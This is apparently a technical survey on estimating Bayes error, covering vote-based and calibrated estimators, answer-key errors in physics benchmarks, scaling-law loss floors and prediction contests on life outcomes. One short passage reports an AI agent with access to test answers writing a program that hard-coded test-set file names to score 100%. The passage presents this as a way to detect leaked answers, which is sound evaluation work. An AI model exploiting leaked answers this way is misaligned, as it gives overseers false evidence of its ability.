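With exact soft labels, this estimate has no bias. For 10,000 items, it is within 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes error with at least 95% probability, regardless of the number of features. The method does not need the inputs, so a hospital could estimate the Bayes error of a diagnosis from its doctors' stated probabilities without storing any patient data. The impossibility theorem does not apply because it concerns methods that use only one label per case.

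Researchers usually approximate η by asking m people to label each item and taking the share who choose the positive class. With few votes per item, the resulting estimate of the Bayes error is too low. If only one person labels each item, every share is 0 or 1, so the estimate is always zero. The table shows an item's average contribution to the estimate, assuming independent votes.

| Votes per item | True value 0.10 | True value 0.30 | True value 0.50 |
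|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Ten votes are enough for an item with a clear majority, but an item with η = ½ contributes too little to the estimated Bayes error even with 50 votes, because one side nearly always gets a majority by chance.

Ishida and colleagues derived a limit on this bias, but it was too loose to be useful. Ushio and colleagues calculate it for CIFAR-10H, a set of human votes on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, with about 50 votes per image. They group the ten classes into animals and everything else. The old limit is then 0.557, which is larger than any possible Bayes error for two classes. (The formula printed by Ishida and colleagues gives 0.415, which is hardly more helpful.)

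The new limit uses the pattern in the table. Ushio and colleagues prove that the bias from an item is always downward and is at most η(1 − η)/(m|2η − 1|), which is small unless η is near ½. It is also never more than √(π/(2m)), or 0.177 with 50 votes. To combine the two limits without knowing η, they need only an upper limit E on the Bayes error. For any threshold t below ½, at most a share E/t of the items can have min(η, 1 − η) above t, since the average would otherwise exceed E. The total bias is therefore at most

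t(1 − t)/((1 − 2t)m) + (E/t)√(π/(2m)).

For E, they use 0.0005, the test error of a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier. With t = 0.065, the two terms are 0.00140 and 0.00136, which gives a limit of 0.00276. This is about 200 times smaller than the old limit but still more than five times the Vision Transformer's error rate, so the new limit is too weak to show whether such an accurate classifier has room to improve.

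### When people are less certain than the recorded labels

Ishida and colleagues compared their Bayes error estimates from the CIFAR-10H votes with the test errors of four classifiers. They divided the ten classes into two groups in four ways. In all four, the Vision Transformer's error rate was below the estimated Bayes error, which should happen only by chance.

They first suspected that the classifier had overfitted to the test images, so they tested it on two other sets. It did slightly worse on a version of the test set without near-copies of training images, and much worse on a newly collected test set, but its error rate was below the estimated Bayes error even on the new images.

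This happens because the two sets of labels were collected differently. The CIFAR-10 images came from internet searches for words such as "frog". They were shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and people then removed the wrong ones. The original label therefore reflects what the full-sized image showed. The voters for CIFAR-10H saw only the shrunken image and had to choose among all ten classes, so they were often less certain. Only 80% of them might choose "frog" for a blurred frog, even though its recorded label is almost certainly "frog".

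The outcome Y in this estimate was therefore the answer of a random voter instead of the recorded label. When Ishida and colleagues scored the Vision Transformer against labels drawn at random from the votes, its error rate was about equal to the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it. They concluded that the model had reached, or nearly reached, the Bayes error for the votes.

The classifier also saw only shrunken images. But people's uncertainty about an image reflects what people can infer from its pixels, and a trained network may be able to infer more.

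The same distinction limits the improved bias guarantee. The figure of 0.00276 assumes that the Bayes error is at most 0.0005, which is the Vision Transformer's error rate on the original labels. The votes are more uncertain than those labels. If the Bayes error for the votes could be as high as 0.01, the formula would allow a bias of up to 0.014.

### Why calibration is not enough

The vote shares can be corrected by calibrating them against the original labels, but calibration alone does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the Bayes error. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the items given a 0.7 probability of being positive are positive. Ushio and colleagues give an example in which two equally common classes never overlap, so the Bayes error is 0, but every item gets a probability of 0.5. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated because half of the items are positive,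 yet the estimated Bayes error is 0.5.

If c is a calibrated score, the average of min(c, 1 − c) is the Bayes error when predicting from the score alone. Because the score is computed from the features, this average equals or overestimates the Bayes error for the full features, apart from sampling error. It is an overestimate when cases with different best guesses receive the same score.

Ushio and colleagues prove that isotonic calibration works if an item with a higher η always has a higher score, even if the scores are far too cautious or too confident. The method sorts the items by score and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits one recorded label per item under squared error. Suppose six items, sorted by score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The labels decrease from the third item to the fourth, so the method replaces both with their average. The calibrated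 probabilities are 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1, and the estimated Bayes error is (½ + ½)/6 ≈ 0.17.

This estimate converges to the Bayes error as the number of items, n, grows. The bound on its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many items. If random noise also affects the scores, as it does with a limited number of votes, the bound has an additional term that does not shrink as n grows.

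On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, estimates from raw vote shares were far too high, and most calibration methods brought them down to plausible values. However, one common method sorts items into 25 groups and uses the share of positives in each, and its estimate for Fashion-MNIST was still well above the error rate of a trained network. Isotonic calibration did better, but it relies on the votes putting the items in the right order, which nobody can confirm for real images. If people find two kinds of image equally confusing and a network can tell them apart, the order is wrong and the estimate will be too high.

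An estimate based on calibrated scores can also measure something narrower than intended. Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error of decisions to accept or reject papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They calibrated the reviewers' average scores against the decisions and got estimates ranging from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022. Ushio and colleagues, who extended the data to 32,829 papers, interpret this quantity as the probability that an ideal reviewer accepts a bad paper or rejects a good one. But the data include no independent record of which papers were good. The estimates measure how well the average score can predict a decision, and the text of the paper or the reviewers' comments might allow better predictions.

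### Tests of the estimators

Since the true Bayes error of a real data set is unknown, Renggli and colleagues devised an indirect test, described in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (2021). It replaces each label with a random one with probability ρ and checks whether an estimator responds correctly. With two classes, the new Bayes error is

ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)R*.

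R* lies between 0 and the error rate E of the best known classifier. If E is 4% and half of the labels are replaced, the new Bayes error must lie between 25% and 27%. FeeBee repeats this for many values of ρ and penalises an estimator according to how far its estimates fall outside the range. Renggli and colleagues used it to compare seven estimators on six data sets of images and text.

When Ushio and colleagues applied the test to soft labels, isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most data sets. Its average violation on Fashion-MNIST was 0.002, compared with about 0.09 for beta calibration.

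FeeBee can identify a bad estimator, but it cannot determine which value between 0 and E, the error rate of the best known classifier, is correct. A method that reported E, adjusted for the added noise, would get a perfect score. The test is therefore informative when E is close to zero and much less so when E is large.

A newer test, *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), uses invented cases for which the Bayes error is known. Programs generate short memos about, for example, a company's finances. Whether the company defaults depends on eight factors and a hidden random adjustment. Each memo describes all eight factors or leaves out one or two, and summing over every hidden state consistent with the memo gives the exact η. In the credit task, the Bayes error is 2.6% with all eight factors, 10.8% without the cash reserves, and 16.7% if the memo also omits when the company's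 debts fall due.

Dai and colleagues tested two nearest-neighbour estimators on the credit task and a similar task about peer review. With 4,000 cases, the estimated range was often entirely above the true Bayes error, especially when the memo gave all eight factors. Each case also included eight irrelevant facts, such as the number of employees. Removing these facts lowered the estimates, but the estimates were still too high. They improved only slowly with larger samples.

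*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) introduces a method that estimates the class densities locally to cope better with many features, and gives minimum sample sizes for different numbers of features. In *An Efficient Bayes Error Rate Estimation Method*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) speed up an existing estimator by grouping the cases and searching for approximate neighbours. For n cases, the number of steps grows in proportion to n(log₂ n)² instead of n², which is about 2,500 times fewer steps for a million cases, ignoring constants. The faster computation does not reduce the number of cases needed. They also prove that the estimator is unbiased, but this can hold only under some conditions on the population, as the example with a trillion numbers shows.

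Some engineers use these estimates before training a model. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) describes a system that takes a data set and a target accuracy, runs several estimators, and uses the lowest estimate to judge whether the target is realistic. Using the lowest makes sense if all the estimators tend to overestimate the Bayes error, as nearest-neighbour methods do when there are too few cases.

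### Errors in answer keys

A well-posed exam question determines its answer, so the Bayes error on such questions should be zero if the answer key is correct. Errors in the key have the same effect as wrong test labels. If 5 of 50 entries are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 90%.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found such errors in their own answer key in *TheoPhysEval*, which tested five AI systems on 50 unpublished research calculations collected from theoretical physicists. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, at first appeared to have made several mistakes. When the physicists rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answer was right in every case they corrected. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The remaining question asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. None of the five systems found the intended solution,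 which depends on a loose reading of the wording.

The problem is much larger in some published benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physicists to review six of them. The table shows the reviewers' findings for 308 cases with an apparent error or a flaw in the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Flawed question or key | Grading error | Model error |
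|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | not available | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | not available | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 19 of the 308 cases were errors by the model. In a typical grading error, an automatic grader marked P/(3√6) wrong because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

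Some of the flawed questions have a positive Bayes error. One CritPt question asks for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the results differ by a factor of four. A solver can't determine from physics alone which answer the key contains. The reviewers removed the uncertainty by adding the missing formula to the question, which amounts to adding a feature.

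On HLE-Physics, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the reviewers removed 86 of the 202 questions. The increase came entirely from removing questions, since the number of correct answers fell from about 96 to about 91. The reviewers had checked only questions on which graders had marked every attempt by this model wrong, so a flawed question stayed in the set if the model's answer happened to match the key. This may make the corrected score somewhat too high.

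The evidence from CritPt is stronger. The company Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32.3% for the same model on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues had physicists derive new solutions to 56 of these problems. With the questions unchanged, the model scored 82.6%, and after repairs it scored 87.5% on the 54 problems that remained. Most of the apparent limit therefore came from the original answer key or the grading.

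### Stopping work and detecting leaked answers

An estimate can justify ending work on a benchmark if the best model's error is close to a trustworthy lower limit on the Bayes error. Ishida and colleagues collected votes on the Fashion-MNIST test images and estimated the Bayes error at 3.48%. An ordinary network had an error rate of 3.85% when scored against labels drawn from the votes. If the estimate is right, the best possible classifier would remove only about a tenth of the network's errors, so designing a better one for these labels is hardly worth the effort. Using better pictures might be worthwhile, because the Fashion-MNIST images are small grey versions of clearer photographs, and the Bayes error with the original photographs could be much lower.

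When deciding whether to stop improving a model, overestimating the Bayes error is more harmful than underestimating it, because a mediocre model can then seem close to the best achievable error. Nearest-neighbour estimates are too high when the neighbours are far away, and estimates from annotators' votes are too high when the annotators are uncertain. Before stopping, it is worth checking the labels of the cases that the best models still get wrong.

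A model may not get close to the Bayes error even when the estimate is low. When Dai and colleagues gave several methods 50 training examples each, the gap between the methods' accuracy and the best possible accuracy in the credit and peer-review tasks was largest where the Bayes error was lowest.

An error rate below the estimated Bayes error may mean that test answers leaked, that the model was lucky, or that the estimate is too high, as with the Vision Transformer. When the Bayes error is known, only leaked answers and luck remain as explanations. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with an AI agent that wrote prediction programs and had access to the test answers. The task was to decide whether someone had hidden a secret letter in a file name. A random file name sometimes contains the right letter by accident, so the best possible expected accuracy on the 500 test cases was 98.2%. One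 of the agent's programs scored 100%, which would happen by luck about once in 10,000 attempts. The program contained a list of the eleven file names in the test set that matched by accident. Under the true probabilities, its expected accuracy was 96.2%, because a new case with one of those file names would probably contain a hidden letter.

Benchmark designers can also create a known limit on purpose. CapBencher, a 2026 method from Dai and colleagues, uses questions with several valid answers and marks one of them, chosen at random, as correct. With two valid answers per question, nobody who hasn't seen the key can expect to score more than 50%. On 100 questions, the standard deviation of a score at that limit is 5 points, so a score of 70 would be strong evidence that the key had leaked.

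## Loss curves of language models and the floor fitted to them

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The Bayes error of this task is the conditional entropy of the next token. Estimators that rely on several labels per item help little here, because a passage of more than a few words rarely occurs twice and so usually has only one recorded continuation. Researchers instead train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fit a formula to their losses, and use it to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and text.

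### A formula with three terms

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

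to the final losses. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the fit determines the other five numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text. The second term is the amount by which a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal, and the third is the cost of training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. On this reading, E is the Bayes error, A/N^α is the approximation error, and B/D^β is the estimation error plus the optimisation error.

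The correspondence is loose. Every training step used new text, so a larger D meant more steps as well as a larger sample, and the third term combines the two effects. The third term is also the same for models of every size, although a richer model class normally has a larger estimation error. E is what remains when the other two terms are zero, so it includes any weakness that all the models share.

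The second term contains more than approximation error. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared models that differ only in the random choices of the training procedure. Combining the predictions of three such 9.7-billion-parameter models gave a loss 2.4% below their average loss. The models share an architecture and training text, so their disagreement comes from which function training happened to find, not from limits on what the class can express. In a family of small models that the researchers trained themselves, this disagreement shrank as the models grew but hardly changed with more data after an early stage of training. A fitted curve would therefore include it in the model-size term. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the power law in N might disappear if one could find the best training method for each size separately.

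### The terms for a model with 70 billion parameters

To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rounded constants in their paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with losses in nats per token. For Chinchilla, they give

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

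If the model stays the same size and the amount of text grows without limit, the last term disappears and the loss approaches 1.77. The loss falls slowly, because halving the last term takes about 12 times as much text. Getting below 1.77 requires a larger model, and according to the formula no model gets below 1.69.

These constants turned out to be inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the losses of 245 training runs from the colours of the points in a published chart, with a precision of about 0.01. It left out five runs that had very little data for the size of the model, because the formula fits them badly, and fitted the formula to the other 240. The table compares the results for Chinchilla.

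| Nats per token | Published constants | Same constants before rounding | New fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Total with unlimited data | 1.773 | 1.779 | 1.899 |

One of the original authors explained that the discrepancy arose because the team had averaged the fitting errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published curve even worse, since it raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

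The three sets of constants agree to within 3% on Chinchilla's total loss, but they disagree on how much of it more data could remove. Unlimited text would lower the loss by 0.163 according to the published constants, but by only 0.075 according to the new fit, which has a larger irreducible term, E. The new E has a standard error of 0.03, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.76 to 1.88 if the formula is correct.

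An error in E matters less for dividing a computing budget, because E is the same for every combination of N and D and so does not affect which combination is best. Hoffmann and colleagues also used two methods that do not involve E, and both led to the advice that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that this advice holds under various changes to the analysis, but a good rule for dividing a budget is not evidence that the fitted floor is right. The exponents do affect which combination is best. The original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the new fit implies about 20, the ratio that Chinchilla had.

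### Other formulas, other floors

Some early formulas had no floor. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the loss is a sum of two power laws, one in model size and one in training steps, so it would fall to zero as both grew without limit. Barkeshli and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out the floor, E, on six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. Without E, the fitted exponent for model size was a little over half as large, and the mean squared error was almost ten times as large.

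The new Chinchilla constants show why leaving out the floor changes the exponent. With unlimited data, they give losses of 2.61, 2.17 and 1.98 for models with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. A power law without a floor is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line through the first and last points has an exponent of 0.06 instead of 0.35, because most of the loss is the floor, which does not shrink as models grow. The line is 0.10 too high at 1 billion parameters, and beyond about 40 billion it falls below the floor of 1.82.

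Including a floor does not make the formula accurate. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve E + B/D^β for each model size to the reconstructed Chinchilla data. The mean squared error was one sixth that of the formula in N and D, and β mostly ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. Some improvement was inevitable because the separate curves have many more adjustable constants. However, two flexible regression methods, one of them a small neural network, predicted held-out runs with just over half the formula's squared error. Neither method has a floor term, so the best predictions within the range of the data were made without estimating the Bayes error.

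*Skaling* (2026) compares the formula with one in which the effects of model size and data interact. Both explain more than 99% of the variance in the losses on one collection of training runs, but for models larger than those in the fit, the original formula's error is three times that of the other. A close fit to existing models is therefore weak evidence about the loss that would remain with infinite model size and data.

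Other theories use the maximum of the size and data terms instead of their sum. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, treat what there is to learn as a long list of independent patterns, whose frequencies decline as a power of their rank. A model learns the common patterns first, and its excess loss is the total frequency of the patterns it has not learned. Model size, data and training time each limit how far down the list the model gets, so only the tightest limit matters. For example, if a pattern's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −1.5, the excess loss falls in proportion to D^(−1/3) when data is the tightest limit. The exponent of 1/3 is similar to the fitted values of β.

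Whether the terms are combined as a sum or a maximum changes the predicted effect of more data on Chinchilla. In the new fit, its size term is slightly larger than its data term, so if only the larger term counted, unlimited text would not lower the loss. Models that divide their budget well have roughly balanced terms, so it is hard to tell from their losses which form is right. Zou and colleagues subtract the Bayes error before their analysis, so their theory does not help to measure it.

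### Estimates in bits per byte

Losses per token are hard to compare because models divide text into tokens in different ways. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore measured loss per byte (a byte is roughly one character in English text). For educational web pages, with at most 512 bytes of preceding text, they extrapolated the losses of publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model they tested under these conditions, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638. If the floor is right, a perfect predictor's loss would be only about 7% lower than that model's.

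The data constrain such a floor only weakly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a common floor to 28 groups of models from five families, using web pages from August 2026 that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The best fit was 0.458 bits per byte, but any value from 0.375 to 0.508 fitted nearly as well. They cut the range off at 0.481 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already achieved that loss, and the floor cannot be higher. Between 0 and 22% of that model's loss is therefore reducible, depending on where in the remaining range the floor lies. They name the uncertain floor as the most important limitation of their results.

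One comparison uses an older set of web pages and an earlier fitted floor of 0.630 bits per byte. GLM-4.5-Base had a loss of 0.602 on the same passages, which is below that floor. Either the floor is too high or the model saw some of the pages in training, which is possible because the pages date from 2019.

A model's own uncertainty cannot replace extrapolation as a way to estimate the floor. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, the average entropy of its predictions equals its loss, whether or not that loss is close to the floor. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 released models using only the models' predictions, the losses fell by less than 0.34%. The models were close to calibrated by this test, yet their losses differed widely.

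The floor also depends on the choice of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits Hoffmann's formula to losses on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, and obtains a floor of 1.87 nats per token. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that natural language has no entropy of its own, because no true random process behind it defines the probabilities. For a context of one or two words, one can count how often each continuation occurs in a given collection. But a context of several hundred words usually occurs only once, and its single continuation is consistent with zero entropy or a large entropy.

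### Context length

The preceding tokens are the features of a language model, so seeing more of them can lower the Bayes error and never raises it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how quickly it falls. If Hₙ is the conditional entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, they assume that

Hₙ − H∞ is proportional to n^(−γ),

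where H∞ is the entropy with unlimited context. They could not count continuations for long contexts, so they trained models on increasing amounts of text and recorded the loss after each number of preceding tokens. Such a loss is an upper limit on Hₙ, and for short contexts it settled down as the training text grew.

The estimate of γ was 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. Three types of transformer gave consistent values for the stories, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. At these rates, halving the gap between Hₙ and H∞ takes about 8 times as much context for the stories and 14 times as much for Wikipedia.

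A floor fitted to models with a short context therefore includes uncertainty that a longer context would remove. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained their floor of 3.18 nats for natural text with small transformers that saw 50 tokens, and a floor of 2.80 nats with ones that saw 100. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so context may not explain the whole difference. The two floors in bits per byte also come from different texts and context lengths. The floor of 0.593 is for a context of 512 bytes, or about 110 tokens, and the floor of 0.458 is for a context of up to 1,024 tokens.

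The amount of training data limits how much context a model can use. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart and found that it declines roughly as n^(−b). Correlations estimated from a sample of D tokens have random errors of around 1/√D, so the model cannot detect correlations weaker than that. It can therefore benefit only from about the last n* tokens, where n* grows in proportion to D^(1/(2b)). Its loss is then close to the conditional entropy for a context of n* tokens, and the excess over H∞ falls in proportion to D^(−γ/(2b)).

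This exponent comes entirely from statistics of the text, and it closely matched the learning curves of models trained on each of the two collections, especially for models with longer contexts. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within n*, and Cagnetta and colleagues do not expect shallow networks to do this.

With too little training data, a model behaves as if it had fewer features. But the tokens it fails to use are part of its input, so the resulting error is estimation error, which more training text reduces. Tokens outside the context window are missing features. They raise the Bayes error, and only a longer window or another way of supplying the same information can lower it.

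### The reliability ceiling

Missing information can limit the answers to a user's request as well as predictions of text. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for a task with input X and desired output Y as

R* = I(X; Y)/H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X)/H(Y).

H(Y) is the entropy of the desired output before the input is known, and the mutual information, I(X; Y), is the part of that entropy that the input removes. A model's output depends on the particular case only through X, so by the data processing inequality the output cannot contain more information about Y than X does, whatever the model's size or architecture.

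Majumdar divides the gap between R* and 1 into two parts. The resolvable gap comes from existing information that someone could supply, such as a database entry or a customer's preferences. The subjective gap comes from judgements that have no fixed answer.

Suppose an assistant has to recommend one of eight books, each equally likely to be the one the reader wants, so H(Y) is 3 bits. The reader's request rules out four of them. The library catalogue would rule out two more, which are on loan, and the choice between the last two depends on taste. The ceiling is 1/3 with the request alone and 2/3 with the catalogue, and the subjective gap is 1/3. Searching a database, adding examples to the prompt and giving a model tools can all raise the ceiling in the same way. Majumdar proves that such additions close at most the resolvable gap, assuming they reveal nothing further about the subjective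 part.

The name "reliability" is somewhat misleading, because R* is not a success rate. If the right answer is "yes" in 90% of cases and the input is irrelevant, R* is 0 even though a model that always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time. In the book example, R* is 2/3 with the catalogue, but the best guess is right only half the time.

R* also depends on which outputs count as the same. Many different programs meet the same specification, so the exact text of a program has positive entropy even when its behaviour has zero entropy. Majumdar acknowledges this and assigns such tasks a ceiling of 1 only if Y stands for what the program does. When several outputs are legitimate but graders compare a model's answer with a single reference, part of the score is luck, and the ranking of models can change between evaluations.

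Majumdar is less convincing on factual questions, which are placed among the tasks with a resolvable gap partly because the input may lack knowledge about the world. But if the facts are fixed, the question determines the answer, and the Bayes predictor gives it. A model that gets a country's capital wrong has positive excess risk, which better training can reduce without adding anything to the question.

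As evidence, Majumdar compares the leading scores on published benchmarks. On mathematics benchmarks where the top five scores were close together, the best score was nearly perfect. On most writing benchmarks, the top scores were also close together but well below the maximum. Different ceilings would produce this pattern, but so could weaknesses shared by models with similar designs and training data. Faulty answer keys can also keep every model below a perfect score, as in the physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues reviewed.

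If each new token has a probability of at least ε of making the output unacceptable, an output of L tokens is acceptable with probability at most e^(−εL). With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, the bound is 37%. The proof assumes that later tokens can never undo an earlier error. This is reasonable when the output is compared word by word with a reference text, but not when graders look only at the final answer to a calculation, because the model may correct a mistake before it reaches the answer. Majumdar also shows that the probability of an acceptable output falls more slowly with length if a checker finds and repairs errors along the way.

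### From text loss to ability

A floor on text loss does not imply a limit on ability, because a text can be uncertain in ways that do not matter for the task. Suppose a mathematics problem has 1,000 equally likely solution texts, which differ in wording but reach the same correct answer. A perfect predictor of these texts has a loss of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats per solution, yet every solution it writes is correct. The Bayes error for the answer is zero because the problem determines the answer.

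Small differences in text loss can also correspond to large differences in ability. A second model might divide half of its probability evenly among the 1,000 correct texts and give the other half to texts with wrong answers. Its solutions would be right only half the time, but its loss would be only ln 2 = 0.69 nats higher per solution. If a solution has 500 tokens, the difference is 0.0014 nats per token, about a twentieth of the standard error of E in the new Chinchilla fit. An analyst who looked only at average text loss could easily conclude that the second model had reached the floor.

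Predicting text and answering correctly can be different goals. If 30% of the web pages that answer a question get it wrong, the ideal predictor of web text gives wrong answers a probability of 30%. The right answer is still the most probable one, as with mislabelled training cases, as long as errors are not too common. If most pages repeat the same mistake, a model that predicts them more accurately becomes more likely to give the wrong answer. Training that rewards correct solutions changes the goal, and the entropy of web text then no longer limits how well a model can do.

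Results from late 2026 agree with this analysis. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, even though language models cannot predict the wording of ordinary text nearly as accurately. The test included only well-defined problems, so it is not evidence about tasks such as forecasting, where the input may not determine the outcome.

A Bayes error of zero does not guarantee that any model will succeed. The product of two primes determines both of them, but if the primes are large enough, no published method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The Bayes predictor can use unlimited computation, whereas a network of fixed size performs a limited number of operations per token, and the resulting shortfall is approximation error. A model that writes out intermediate steps performs more operations before it answers, which in effect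 enlarges its model class. It can then solve some problems that it could not solve in a single step, without any new information.

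## Prediction contests on human lives

A person's life can't be rerun to see whether the same features lead to the same outcome, so a wrong prediction may be due to chance or to a poor predictor. Some social scientists have tried to tell the two apart with contests in which many teams predict the same outcomes from the same data. They use the best score to estimate how predictable the outcomes are.

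### The common task method

In a prediction contest, the organisers give the teams the features of every case but the outcomes of only some cases, which form the training set. The teams predict the hidden outcomes, and the organisers score all the predictions the same way. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace this design, known as the common task method, to the US defence research agency DARPA, which adopted it in the late 1980s to check whether the AI research it funded was making progress.

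Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, explain why the results are credible. Overfitting cannot explain a high score, because the teams never see the hidden outcomes. Hundreds of researchers have tried, so a low score cannot be blamed on the choices of one.

The best team's error, like any test error, is only an upper limit on the Bayes error, because all the teams may have missed a better predictor. Freiesleben and Zezulka name two conditions under which low scores would show that an outcome is inherently hard to predict. First, the methods must be diverse enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best team to come close to the Bayes predictor. Second, the low scores must not result from missing features or a poorly defined outcome.

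### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik and colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge in 2017, using a long-term study of children born in large US cities around 2000. For each of 4,242 families, competing teams received 12,942 variables covering the years from the child's birth to age 9. They had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and eviction, and the main carer's layoff and job training.

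Among 160 teams, the best R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.19 for school grades, about 0.2 for material hardship and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. A simple regression did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

The errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Low scores produce both patterns almost automatically, so the patterns are weak evidence that chance determined what the submissions failed to predict. Suppose two teams make calibrated predictions that each have an R² of 0.2 and are uncorrelated with each other. The mean squared difference between each team's predictions and the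 truth is 0.8 times the variance of the outcome, while the difference between the two teams' predictions is only 0.4 times the variance. And if all teams predict values near the average, a child with exceptional grades will have a large error in every submission, even if a better method could have predicted those grades.

Combining submissions is a more informative test. The two teams with uncorrelated predictions could add them together and reach an R² of 0.4. When Salganik and colleagues combined the real submissions, accuracy hardly improved, so the teams had mostly found the same signal.

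The training set contained only about 2,100 families, far fewer than the number of variables. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude that the contest supports the claim that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor, especially for young people from disadvantaged groups, but not the broader claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Researchers later interviewed some of the families to look for information that the variables had missed.

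A follow-up provides direct evidence of estimation error. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, used half of the same families to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the selected method predicted no better than the training average. For 31%, it did worse than a regression on a single feature, although that regression was among the candidates. Apart from luck in the test cases, the Bayes predictor would do at least as well as both the average and the regression. Cantrell and colleagues attribute the selected method's worse performance than the single-feature regression to the difficulty of picking the best method with so little data.

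Outcomes averaged from several survey answers were easier to predict than single answers, with a median R² of 0.06 instead of 0.02. The researchers had expected this, because averaging cancels some of the noise in individual answers. Measurement noise in the outcome may therefore explain part of the low R² for single answers.

### Births in the Netherlands

A newer contest, PreFer ("Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands"), had far more data. Teams used information up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*.

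In the first phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams worked with a long-running household survey that has more than 30,000 variables on subjects such as health, values, relationships and plans for children. Outcomes were known for only 987 people in the training set and 395 in the test set. In the second phase, 12 teams worked with government registers of the whole population, with about 4 million people in the training set and over 1 million in the test set. The registers record income, education, jobs and addresses, and they link people to their relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. They do not record opinions or plans, and the organisers left out medical data.

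The organisers ranked the teams by F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of predicted births that happened, and recall is the share of actual births that the model predicted. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table compares the winning models with two simple baselines. The demographic baseline uses age, gender, education, partnership and existing children. The intentions baseline uses only people's answers about whether and when they hoped to have a child.

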